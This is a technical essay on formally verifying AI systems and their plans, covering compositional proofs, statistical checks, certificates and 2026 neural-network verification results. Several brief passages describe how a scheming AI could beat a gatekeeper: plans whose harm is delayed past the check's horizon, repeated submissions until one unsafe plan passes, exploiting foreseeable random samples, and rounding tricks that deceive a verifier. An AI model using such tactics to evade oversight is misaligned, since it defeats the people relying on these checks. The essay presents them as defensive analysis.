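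A tank with 8 litres or less ends the step with at most 10. A fuller tank has its valve shut, so its level can't rise. Each tank is therefore safe if its assumption holds. For every tank after the first, it holds because the previous tank never sends more than 2 litres. For the first tank, somebody has to establish the same limit on the outside supply. The proof consists of 20 small checks and 19 comparisons between neighbours, and no program has to examine any of the 6.7 × 10²⁰ joint states.

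This saving comes from ignoring most of how the parts affect one another, and sometimes the ignored detail matters. If the platform under the tanks can bear only 150 litres of water, the guarantees are too weak, since they allow 10 litres in every tank and 200 in total. The tanks might never all be full at once, but an engineer would have to add that fact to the interfaces before it could be used in the proof. The interfaces have to be strong enough to prove the property of the whole system while still being ones that every part can meet.

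Some parts of a system, such as a self-driving car's image recogniser, have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques that automatically work out how to divide a system and what each part must guarantee. The system can be divided in time as well as space, so a verifier might check a car's approach to a junction separately from its turn.

### Shorter horizons

Another way to make checking easier is to prove safety for only a limited number of steps. In bounded model checking, a solver looks for a failure within, say, the next 50 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues say that engineers often settle for this and give up assurance that the design is correct after that. A bounded check can prove that a system is always safe only if the bound is large enough to cover every state the system can reach, and such a bound is often unrealistically large.

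A short horizon suits a gatekeeper that approves one plan at a time, but safety at the last step isn't enough. The plan 2, 2, 1 can leave the tank at exactly 10 litres. That is acceptable if the controller can choose to add nothing in the next hour, but not if that hour's supply is already on its way. The specification should also require the plan to end in a state from which a simple backup can keep the system safe.

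Delayed harm is harder to check for. A plan for a water network might pass a check that covers a week but corrode the pipes over ten years. An AI that wanted to cause damage could look for such plans, so the check's time horizon has to be at least as long as the slowest harm the specification is meant to prevent.

### Simulation with a known error

Estimating a probability to within a fixed margin can be easy even when computing it exactly is infeasible. Suppose the drain varies evenly and independently, as before, and the specification tolerates a 5 per cent risk of overflow. The gatekeeper simulates the plan 2, 2, 2 many times and counts the overflows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true risk exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²) after n independent runs. With 8,635 runs, the chance that the true risk is 2 or more percentage points above the observed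 rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The observed rate will probably be close to the true risk of 2.1 per cent, which is more than 2 points below the 5 per cent limit, so the gatekeeper can approve the plan.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. Twenty tanks need no more runs than one, although each run takes longer.

Ruling out very small risks takes many more runs. To show with the same confidence that a plan fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the gatekeeper would need about 69,000 runs without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a billion, it would need about 7 billion.

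An AI could also exploit the remaining chance of error. If each unsafe plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing and the AI submits 1,000 of them, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes. The operator has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. The random numbers must stay secret until the AI has submitted its plan, or the AI could design a plan that fails only in cases that the simulation will miss. Simulation also needs a model that assigns probabilities. If the model gives only a range for the drain, sampling from that range is weak evidence about the worst case.

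### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative assurance to a proof that people can read.

| Level | What the verifier does | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | Runs tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly varied at level 3 | The system passed those tests |
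| 4 and 5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures; at level 5, the search also uses the system's internal states | The search found no failure |
| 6 and 7 | Uses a method that would cover every case if it ran for ever; level 7 starts where failures seem likeliest | The estimate will eventually be right |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run | The known share of cases covered |
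| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The risk in the model is no higher than the bound |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and a person can follow why |

Levels 1 to 5 provide evidence but no guarantee. Levels 6 and 7 can count as asymptotic guarantees, but they are a poor basis for a gatekeeper because it has to decide at a particular moment.

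The value of level 8 depends on the reported coverage. A computer that examined a billion joint states of the twenty tanks every second would cover less than 0.005 per cent of them in a year. Even 99 per cent coverage could be inadequate if the remaining states were the most likely ones. The simulation of the plan 2, 2, 2 fits level 8 best, because its error is known after a finite run. It does not reach level 9 because there is a small chance that the stated bound is wrong.

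The step from level 9 to level 10 matters less than it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people need to understand only the small checker. The proof can therefore run to millions of lines, because no person has to follow it.

### Functions as certificates

A certificate can also be a function that assigns a number to each state. If the number always changes in the right direction from one moment to the next, the system is safe over any period, so the verifier never has to trace a whole run.

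A Lyapunov function is like height in a valley. It is lowest at the state where the system should settle, and it falls as the system moves. If outside disturbances continue, the function may rise a little near the bottom, but it must still fall wherever its value is higher.

If a tank holds x litres, fills at a litres per hour and drains at a rate of half its contents per hour, its level changes at the rate a − x/2. By the chain rule, the Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate 2x(a − x/2) = 2ax − x².

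Capucci and Myers use a standard condition for systems with inputs. The rate of change of V, plus an amount that grows with V, must never exceed an allowance that depends only on the input. With V/2 as the amount and 2a² as the allowance, the condition is:

2a² ≥ (2ax − x²) + x²/2

Subtracting the right side from the left gives 2a² − 2ax + x²/2, which equals ½(2a − x)². A square is never negative, so the condition holds for every level and every inflow. If the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per hour, the allowance is at most 8. V must then fall whenever x²/2 is more than 8, which happens when the level is above 4 litres. A tank that starts with 5 litres will therefore never hold more than 5, however the inflow varies within that limit.

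These certificates can be combined. If twenty such tanks stand in a row and all start at 5 litres or less, the first sends at most 2.5 litres per hour to the second. By the same condition, the second tank's level falls whenever it is above 5 litres, so it also stays at or below 5. The same argument applies to each later tank.

Loops are harder to handle. Suppose a pump returns all the water from the last tank to the first while 2 litres per hour still arrive from outside. No set of limits is consistent, because water keeps entering and none leaves. If the pump returns only half, a limit of 8 litres works for every tank. The last tank then sends out at most 4 litres per hour, of which 2 return to the first tank. With the 2 from outside, the first tank receives at most 4, which keeps it at or below 8. Engineers call this a small-gain argument, because a disturbance must shrink on its way round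 the loop. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that methods for large networks rely mainly on such arguments. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, express the requirement as a condition on how much "slack" each part has. They provide the algebra for joining certified parts and leave practical tools to future work.

A barrier function puts a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and the verifier shows that no step crosses it. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) includes a test system with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which both start between 0 and 1. The system is unsafe if both reach 3. At each step, the new values are:

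- x₁ becomes 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.03
- x₂ becomes 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.05

The paper trains a neural network with 20 neurons as the certificate, but this system is simple enough to certify by hand, by showing that x₁ never exceeds 1.2 and x₂ never exceeds 2.4. Raising either quantity can only raise the next values, so it is enough to check the case in which both are at their limits. The next values are then 1.17 and 2.37, both within the limits, so the system never becomes unsafe.

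When the system involves chance, the corresponding certificate is a supermartingale, a function of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If this function is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000. This is a level 9 guarantee and requires no simulation, but it depends on finding such a function.

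### Speed and scale so far

Giacobbe and colleagues used small neural networks as certificates for computer chips. In one example, a buffer fills with 7 packets, empties, and fills again. To prove that it will always become full again, they give each state a positive whole number. The number is 8 when the buffer is empty and falls by 1 with each packet until it reaches 1, when the buffer is full. It then jumps to 14 and falls again while the buffer empties. The verifier only needs to confirm that the number falls on every step that doesn't start from a full buffer. A positive whole number can't keep falling forever, so the buffer must eventually fill.

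For larger designs, they train a network on random runs to produce such numbers. A solver then looks for any step where the number doesn't fall as it should. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If it proves there are none, the design meets its requirement for all time. Because the network is only a certificate, unreliable training can't make the proof unsound.

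They ran this method and four existing tools on 194 verification tasks from ten chip designs, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks completed, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC, another academic tool | 57 |
| Second commercial tool | 0 |

However, the method failed on all ten versions of a display controller because the training got stuck, while the leading commercial tool completed all ten. The designs tested are common building blocks, such as counters and transmitters, and are much smaller than a whole processor.

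On 97 per cent of the tasks, the solver took longer to check the network than the researchers' program took to train it, which complicates the idea that checking is the quick part. For the largest version of a temperature-sensor controller, training took two minutes and the whole process took 3.6 hours, whereas the leading commercial tool needed 13 minutes. A function can be a very short certificate, but showing that it works in every state requires a search of its own. For a quick final check, an operator would need the solver to write out its reasoning as a formal proof, which could be very long.

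For physical systems, the scale is smaller still. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on a ring of connected parts with up to eight variables, and describes verification in high dimensions as an open challenge. Dividing the system helps here too. In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) worked part by part to verify systems that were too large for current solvers to handle whole. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports that, for a line of human-driven and automated vehicles, reusing existing controllers and retraining only locally cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61.

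These times are short enough for some real uses, but the systems are far simpler than a national grid. A verifier can divide the work of checking a grid because grids have many similar parts with limited connections, but a human body or an economy has no such obvious divisions.

### Proof by questioning

A verifier can sometimes avoid a long proof by asking questions. Suppose someone claims that two drinks taste different, and the verifier can't tell them apart. The verifier secretly chooses one at random, offers the person a sip and asks which it was. Someone who can't taste the difference has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Every problem in PSPACE, including the chip-verification problem that probably has no short written certificates, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. However, the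 party giving the answers may need an enormous amount of computation.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained AI models to convince a verifier of this kind. They tested the models on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the right side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier does this arithmetic and confirms that 6 divides both numbers.

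A model with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 96 per cent of the test inputs. When its training included no examples of the intermediate steps, it did so for only 60 per cent. The verifier rejects every wrong answer, whichever model submits it, so a poor model wastes time but can't cause an error. In this test the model sent its proof without any questions from the verifier, so the result shows little about how well models would handle a long exchange.

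For each task, Amit and colleagues' method needs a separately trained model and a verifier that a person has designed and proved sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores learned verifiers as an alternative, which would save that labour but require people to trust another neural network.

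## The cost of verifying a neural network itself

A verifier can check a plan without looking inside the AI that wrote it, but some guarantees require neural network verification. An operator may deploy a network as the policy, for example to adjust a valve hundreds of times a second, which leaves no time to check each setting separately. If a network is part of the specification or the world model, or serves as a certificate, a proof about a plan has to include facts about that network. Somebody may also want a proof about the weights of the core AI system, which are the numbers set by training.

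### Proving a property for every input

A verification task consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have. The verifier has to prove that every input in the set leads to an output with the property, or find an input that doesn't. For a network that controls the water tank, the set is every safe level, and the property is a limit on the inflow.

Most of the networks that people verify consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a function called ReLU. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Here is a network with two such units, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1:

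y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. The simplest way to check this is to track the lowest and highest value each unit can have. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, so a tool that stopped here would have to report "unknown". The bound is loose because it allows both units to output 1 together, which can't happen since a − b and b − a are never both positive.

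Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If a is at least b, then y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, then y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by using slanted lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2. The a's and b's cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. Slanted bounds work here because they retain each unit's dependence on the inputs.

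They fail on a slightly larger network:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(1 − a − b)

The true maximum is still 1, but the same lines only give y ≤ 2. The verifier has to split on the signs of both a − b and a + b − 1, which makes four cases. When both are positive, for example, y = (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, which is at most 1.

### Why the number of cases can explode

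A unit is undecided if some inputs in the set turn it on and others turn it off. With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. Within any one combination, the network is a linear formula that a computer can maximise quickly, but 300 undecided units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many of these are impossible, such as both units being on in the first example, but no known method can always search the rest quickly.

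Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A fast method for every network would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of puzzles from the annual competition for neural network verifiers that shows why verifying a network can be hard. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Further units detect any x strictly between 0 and 1. The whole network can output "no failures"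 for some input only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and they are among the best-known NP-complete problems.

A violation of a property is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it. If the property holds, there may be no short proof that it does. Guaranteed-safe AI needs proofs that properties hold, which are harder to check.

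### Bounds and branches

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines slanted bounds with splitting. It encloses each unit between two straight lines and works out what those lines imply for the output. A graphics processor can do this for many cases at once.

The line below an undecided unit can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. In the two-unit network, a slope of 1 for ReLU(a − b) and 0 for ReLU(b − a) gives y ≥ a − b, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the name refers to adjusting these slopes step by step until the bound is as tight as the program can make it.

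If the bound is still too loose, the program picks an undecided unit and creates two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The β refers to the way the program uses each assumption when it computes the bounds. An assumption about one unit often decides others, and the program drops a case once the bound for that case proves the property. Computer scientists call this branch and bound. It ends when no cases remain, when the program finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

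SuperSimple, one entrant in the competition, does not use splitting. It searches for counterexamples, computes slanted bounds and then stops. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, though it also gave 14 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. On 200 tasks with networks that sort photos into 100 categories, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples but did not prove the property in any task. α,β-CROWN also found 33 counterexamples, and it proved the property in 127 other tasks. This comparison overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because the people who set these tasks had removed any that basic slanted bounds could prove.

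### Results from the 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, had 24 sets of tasks in 2026. It had 16 in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each tool ran on a single rented machine. The time limit per task was 20 seconds for some of the smallest networks and averaged 20 minutes for the largest.

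α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But nearly a third of the tasks came from one set with networks of only about 4,000 parameters, so the overall share is a poor guide to what happens with larger ones. The results for individual sets vary much more.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
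|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction for electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
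| Photo classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Results on ACAS Xu show how much verifiers have improved. Its 45 networks, each with 300 units, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz and colleagues first verified them, single tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

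α,β-CROWN proved every VGGNet-16 task, even though VGGNet-16 has roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The difficulty of verification depends less on the size of the network than on how many units are undecided, meaning that they could be on or off depending on which allowed input the network receives. Some of the VGGNet-16 tasks let only one pixel change, so nearly every unit stays on or stays off. ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, so a much larger share of the units can be undecided.

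A network's wiring also affects how much computation verification takes, even if its behaviour stays the same. For x between 0 and 1, a unit that outputs x gives the same result as ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5, but the longer version has two undecided units where the original had none. The program Relusplitter makes changes of this kind to produce harder tasks for the competition. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 tasks, proving 96 of them, while Bright, a newer tool, proved only 58.

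The grid tasks come closest to the uses that proposers of guaranteed-safe AI have in mind. The network predicts a good way to run the generators for a given demand. The verifier then bounds how far the prediction can break physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line, when demand varies around a chosen starting point. These bounds are useful, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the tasks. But the task setters say their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws, and each proof covers a single prediction, not how the grid behaves from one minute to the next.

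The safety certificates cover behaviour over time. For these, the verifier must prove a condition at every state within fixed limits, as a guarantee for a deployed controller requires. The systems have two to six variables.

### What verifiers have proved about transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because attention, the step that determines how much each word draws on the others, multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.

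If q and k lie between 0 and 1, their product is never above either of them, so a verifier can use either as an upper bound. At q = 1 and k = 0, though, the product is 0 and the bound q gives 1. The smaller of q and k would be a tighter bound, but it isn't linear, and the cases multiply as the verifier works through the layers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) writes the smaller value as q − ReLU(q − k), so that existing methods for ReLU can handle it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested this on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 tasks for each, and got more precise results on most of them. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

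The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. In each task, a tool checks whether the network keeps the same label for a photo when every colour value may shift by up to 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN completed the proof for 123 of the 200 tasks, within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the task setters had removed nearly all the tasks that had counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported a proof every time could have scored full marks. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other tasks.

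For language models that people have used, the proofs cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds on attention in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers. OpenAI released this version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 2019. The test used five samples of text, and checking one sample in the first layer took about a second.

Running the model on every possible text is impractical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its output would have to try all of them in the worst case. To do better, the verifier needs a set of inputs structured enough to be described compactly.

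### Size and subject matter

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that verified models "are not real models". Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. One with 200 billion has about 1,400 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 2.6 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition.

Faster verifiers would narrow that gap, but the property to prove would still have to be stated exactly. "The label stays the same when each colour value shifts by at most 1/255" is an exact statement about numbers, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "the reply is harmless". Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties are harder to identify and define for generative models than for classifiers. A language model also produces a reply one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so a property of a whole reply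 may involve hundreds of runs of the network.

One task in the competition comes closer to verifying safe conversation. Some laws require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human when a user asks, so a developer might want proof that the chatbot will recognise the question however the user words it. The task setters collected such questions, along with medical ones, and generated rewordings that kept the meaning. A language model turned every version into a list of numbers. For each original question, the setters drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all its rewordings. The task was to verify that a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box.

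α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 failures may be harmless.

Proofs about images are also narrow. Each of the 200 proofs attempted for the vision transformers concerns one photo and others almost identical to it. A high success rate is statistical evidence about similar photos, but it isn't a proof about the next one the camera takes. There is also little earlier work on verifying probabilistic specifications, such as a chance of harm below 1 in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that work on certifying transformers has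 concentrated on small changes to the input rather than the probability of rare events.

### Shorter proofs through interpretability

A verifier might have to check fewer cases if people first used mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's parts compute, to work out how the network does its job. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

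A small model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them is a valid but long proof of its accuracy. Suppose an analyst finds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof could then check how much more attention the model gives one number than another for each of the 4,096 pairs, check the copying separately, and combine the results. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

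Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small, patternless errors in the model's behaviour that no explanation covered, because their worst cases added up.

Approximation errors can compound severely in a deeper model. Suppose an analyst replaces each of a model's 22 layers with a simplified version that is off by at most 0.01. If no layer enlarges the errors it receives, the total error is at most 0.22, but if each layer can double them, the bound rises to about 42,000, which is too large to be useful.

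*BlockCert* (2025) applies this kind of sum to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The theorem for adding up the errors is proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But each block's error is measured on sample text, and the limit on how much each block enlarges errors is partly assumed. *BlockCert* explicitly makes no claim about all possible inputs.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove results that hold for a whole set of inputs, but only one layer at a time. They study the readable stand-ins that researchers train to imitate part of a language model. A safety auditor could block a request because a stand-in shows that it activates a feature labelled "pathogen", which might happen with a single sentence. They used a verifier to bound how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when somebody replaces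 words with synonyms. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers, arguably until the labels stopped being meaningful.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained a stand-in for GPT-2's sixth layer so that the verifier could prove tighter bounds, which reduced the proven gap by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may partly explain this, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. They also couldn't track a set of inputs through the whole model, because verifiers "do not scale yet". They built a new set at each layer instead, so their results don't combine into a proof about GPT-2.

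### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks often treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round. In the standard 32-bit format for decimal numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Consider an alarm that depends on a network with one unit, where x lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, y always equals x, so a verifier could prove that y exceeds 0.5 whenever x does. But on a computer that uses the 32-bit format, y is always 0, so the alarm never sounds. Training is unlikely to produce such a unit by accident, but someone could add one to deceive the verifier. The rounding also depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

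In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its conditions exactly and recomputed the output with fixed software. If the output satisfies its condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is rounded and can differ from the result of the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume.

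A proof that treats these numbers as real numbers can still apply to the machine if it leaves enough margin for rounding error. For example, if the exact output is at most 0.9, the allowed maximum is 1 and rounding can't shift the output by more than 0.01, the machine's output also stays within the maximum. Hatfield-Dodds's claim that such a proof's conclusions are "completely irrelevant" is therefore too strong. A verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third, say their tool is sound in this respect on ordinary processors. But these remedies need a limit on the total rounding error. Finding a useful one would be much harder for a large language model, which performs billions of operations per token, often with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

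Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. They counted one such answer from α,β-CROWN and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote over two months. A good score alone therefore doesn't justify relying on one of these programs in a gatekeeper. Researchers are working on verifiers that support each positive result with a certificate, and the organisers aim to require certificates in the longer term.

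### Replies to the objection about weights

Hatfield-Dodds objected in 2024 that weights are intractable to reason about, even in models with only a few billion parameters. The results from 2026 largely support his objection for language models. The proofs about GPT-2 concern single layers of a small, old model, and the competition's transformers are far smaller still. But he is wrong about networks in general, since verifiers now routinely prove useful properties of small controllers.

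The proposers usually reply that a gatekeeper can check the outputs instead. This avoids the problem but gives up some of what a proof about the network would provide. As Dolcetti and colleagues point out, a network needs to be verified only once unless it changes. A gatekeeper has to check every output, and the operator has to wait for the result. The operator also has no assurance that the AI will produce an acceptable output when one is needed. These drawbacks may be tolerable when scheduling power stations for the next day, but not for a controller that has to react within milliseconds.

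Another reply is to turn the network into ordinary code and verify the code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and automatically extracted working Python programs for 32 of them. Such a program can replace the network, so nobody has to verify the network, but the program may perform worse on more complicated tasks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so he expects that some networks will remain and that people will still have to deal with their risks.

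Alternatively, the operator can keep the network and prove that it stays close to the simpler program. One set of tasks in the competition does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The task designers divided the possible positions and headings into regions and approximated the network with a linear formula in each. The verifier then had to show that the network's output never differs from the formula by more than a set margin. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 tasks, proving the bound in 59 of them. An engineer could therefore reason about the formulas, allow for the margin, and apply the conclusion to the network.

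This approach again requires verifying a network, which was feasible here because the network's input had been reduced to four numbers. The real controller takes camera images as input. The task setters used a version from earlier research that joins the controller to a second network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The proofs hold for the images this generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would capture.

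Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. During training, the program computes the worst output that the bounds allow for each example and adjusts the weights to improve it. This tends to leave fewer undecided units, but it reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos in ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. The guarantee is that the network still gives the right label when every colour value shifts by up to the stated amount.

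| Photos and allowed shift | Network | Correct | Proved correct under every allowed shift | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained without regard to verification have for years classified more than 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photos correctly. A guarantee against shifts of 2/255 therefore lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points and still covers only about two-thirds of the photos. A guarantee against shifts of 8/255 lowers accuracy by nearly 40 points.

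The wide network recognises photos better than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about its robustness. The wide network may be no less robust, since it would reach 74.6 per cent if every unsettled case turned out to be robust, compared with 72.6 per cent for the standard one. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks timed out after using about 35 days of computing in total. Ladner and colleagues describe verification as a major bottleneck for this line of work, since better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantee.

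Training for verifiability also limits the choice of network. In ARIA's workflow, developers train a network to suit the verifier and then prove a property of it. They can't start from whichever network performs best, because they have to choose the size, components and training method with the proof in mind.

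## How the method fits different kinds of AI system

Suppose four operators run identical water tanks, with the same world model and the same 10-litre limit. Only the AI that decides how much water to add is different:

- a language model that writes a plan or a program
- a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward
- a planner, which searches through possible plans and predicts where each would lead
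- a network that goes on learning while it runs the tank

If guaranteed-safe AI were architecture-neutral in every sense, all four operators would have the same amount of work to do.

### The same tank with four AI systems

The language model can submit a plan with its certificate, or a program such as the rule that adds 2 litres when the tank holds 8 litres or less. Once the program has passed its check, it runs the tank without the language model.

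The neural controller reads the tank's water level and sets the inflow one step at a time instead of submitting a plan. Each new setting depends on how much water has drained since the last one. The operator can either verify the neural network, proving that it never adds more water than the tank has room for, or check each setting before the valve moves. The controller outputs only settings, so another component has to supply any certificates.

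A planner works out the consequences of a plan as it searches. Dalrymple and colleagues describe automated planners as potentially "self-verifying", because they can restrict their search to plans that reach the goal and meet the safety specification. If the planner uses the gatekeeper's world model, it produces the bounds as a by-product. But then neither the planner nor the gatekeeper accounts for anything that model leaves out, such as rain.

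Some planners use a learned network to predict the consequences of actions. The gatekeeper can check the finished plan against a separate world model, so nobody has to verify the network. If the network predicts poorly, the gatekeeper rejects more plans.

If a system keeps learning, a proof about its network holds only until the weights change, but a check on each setting doesn't depend on the weights.

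| AI system | What the verifier checks | Must it verify a neural network? | How often | What is likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes plans or code | The plan or program, or each action if the agent acts as it goes | No | Once per plan or program, or before every action | The specification, when harm depends on what words mean |
| Neural controller | The network, or each command with a backup plan | Only if the proof is about the network | Once per version, or at every step | The time limit, or the lack of a safe fallback |
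| Planner with an explicit model | The plan | No | For every new plan | A gap in the model that the planner and the checker share |
| Planner with a learned model | The plan, against a separate world model | Only if the learned model also serves as the world model | For every new plan | Usefulness, because bad predictions lead to rejected plans |
| System that keeps learning | Each command, or each new version of the network | Only if the proof is about the network | At every step, or after every update | Proofs that go out of date, or gaps in the world model that learning finds |

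### Finished outputs and continuous control

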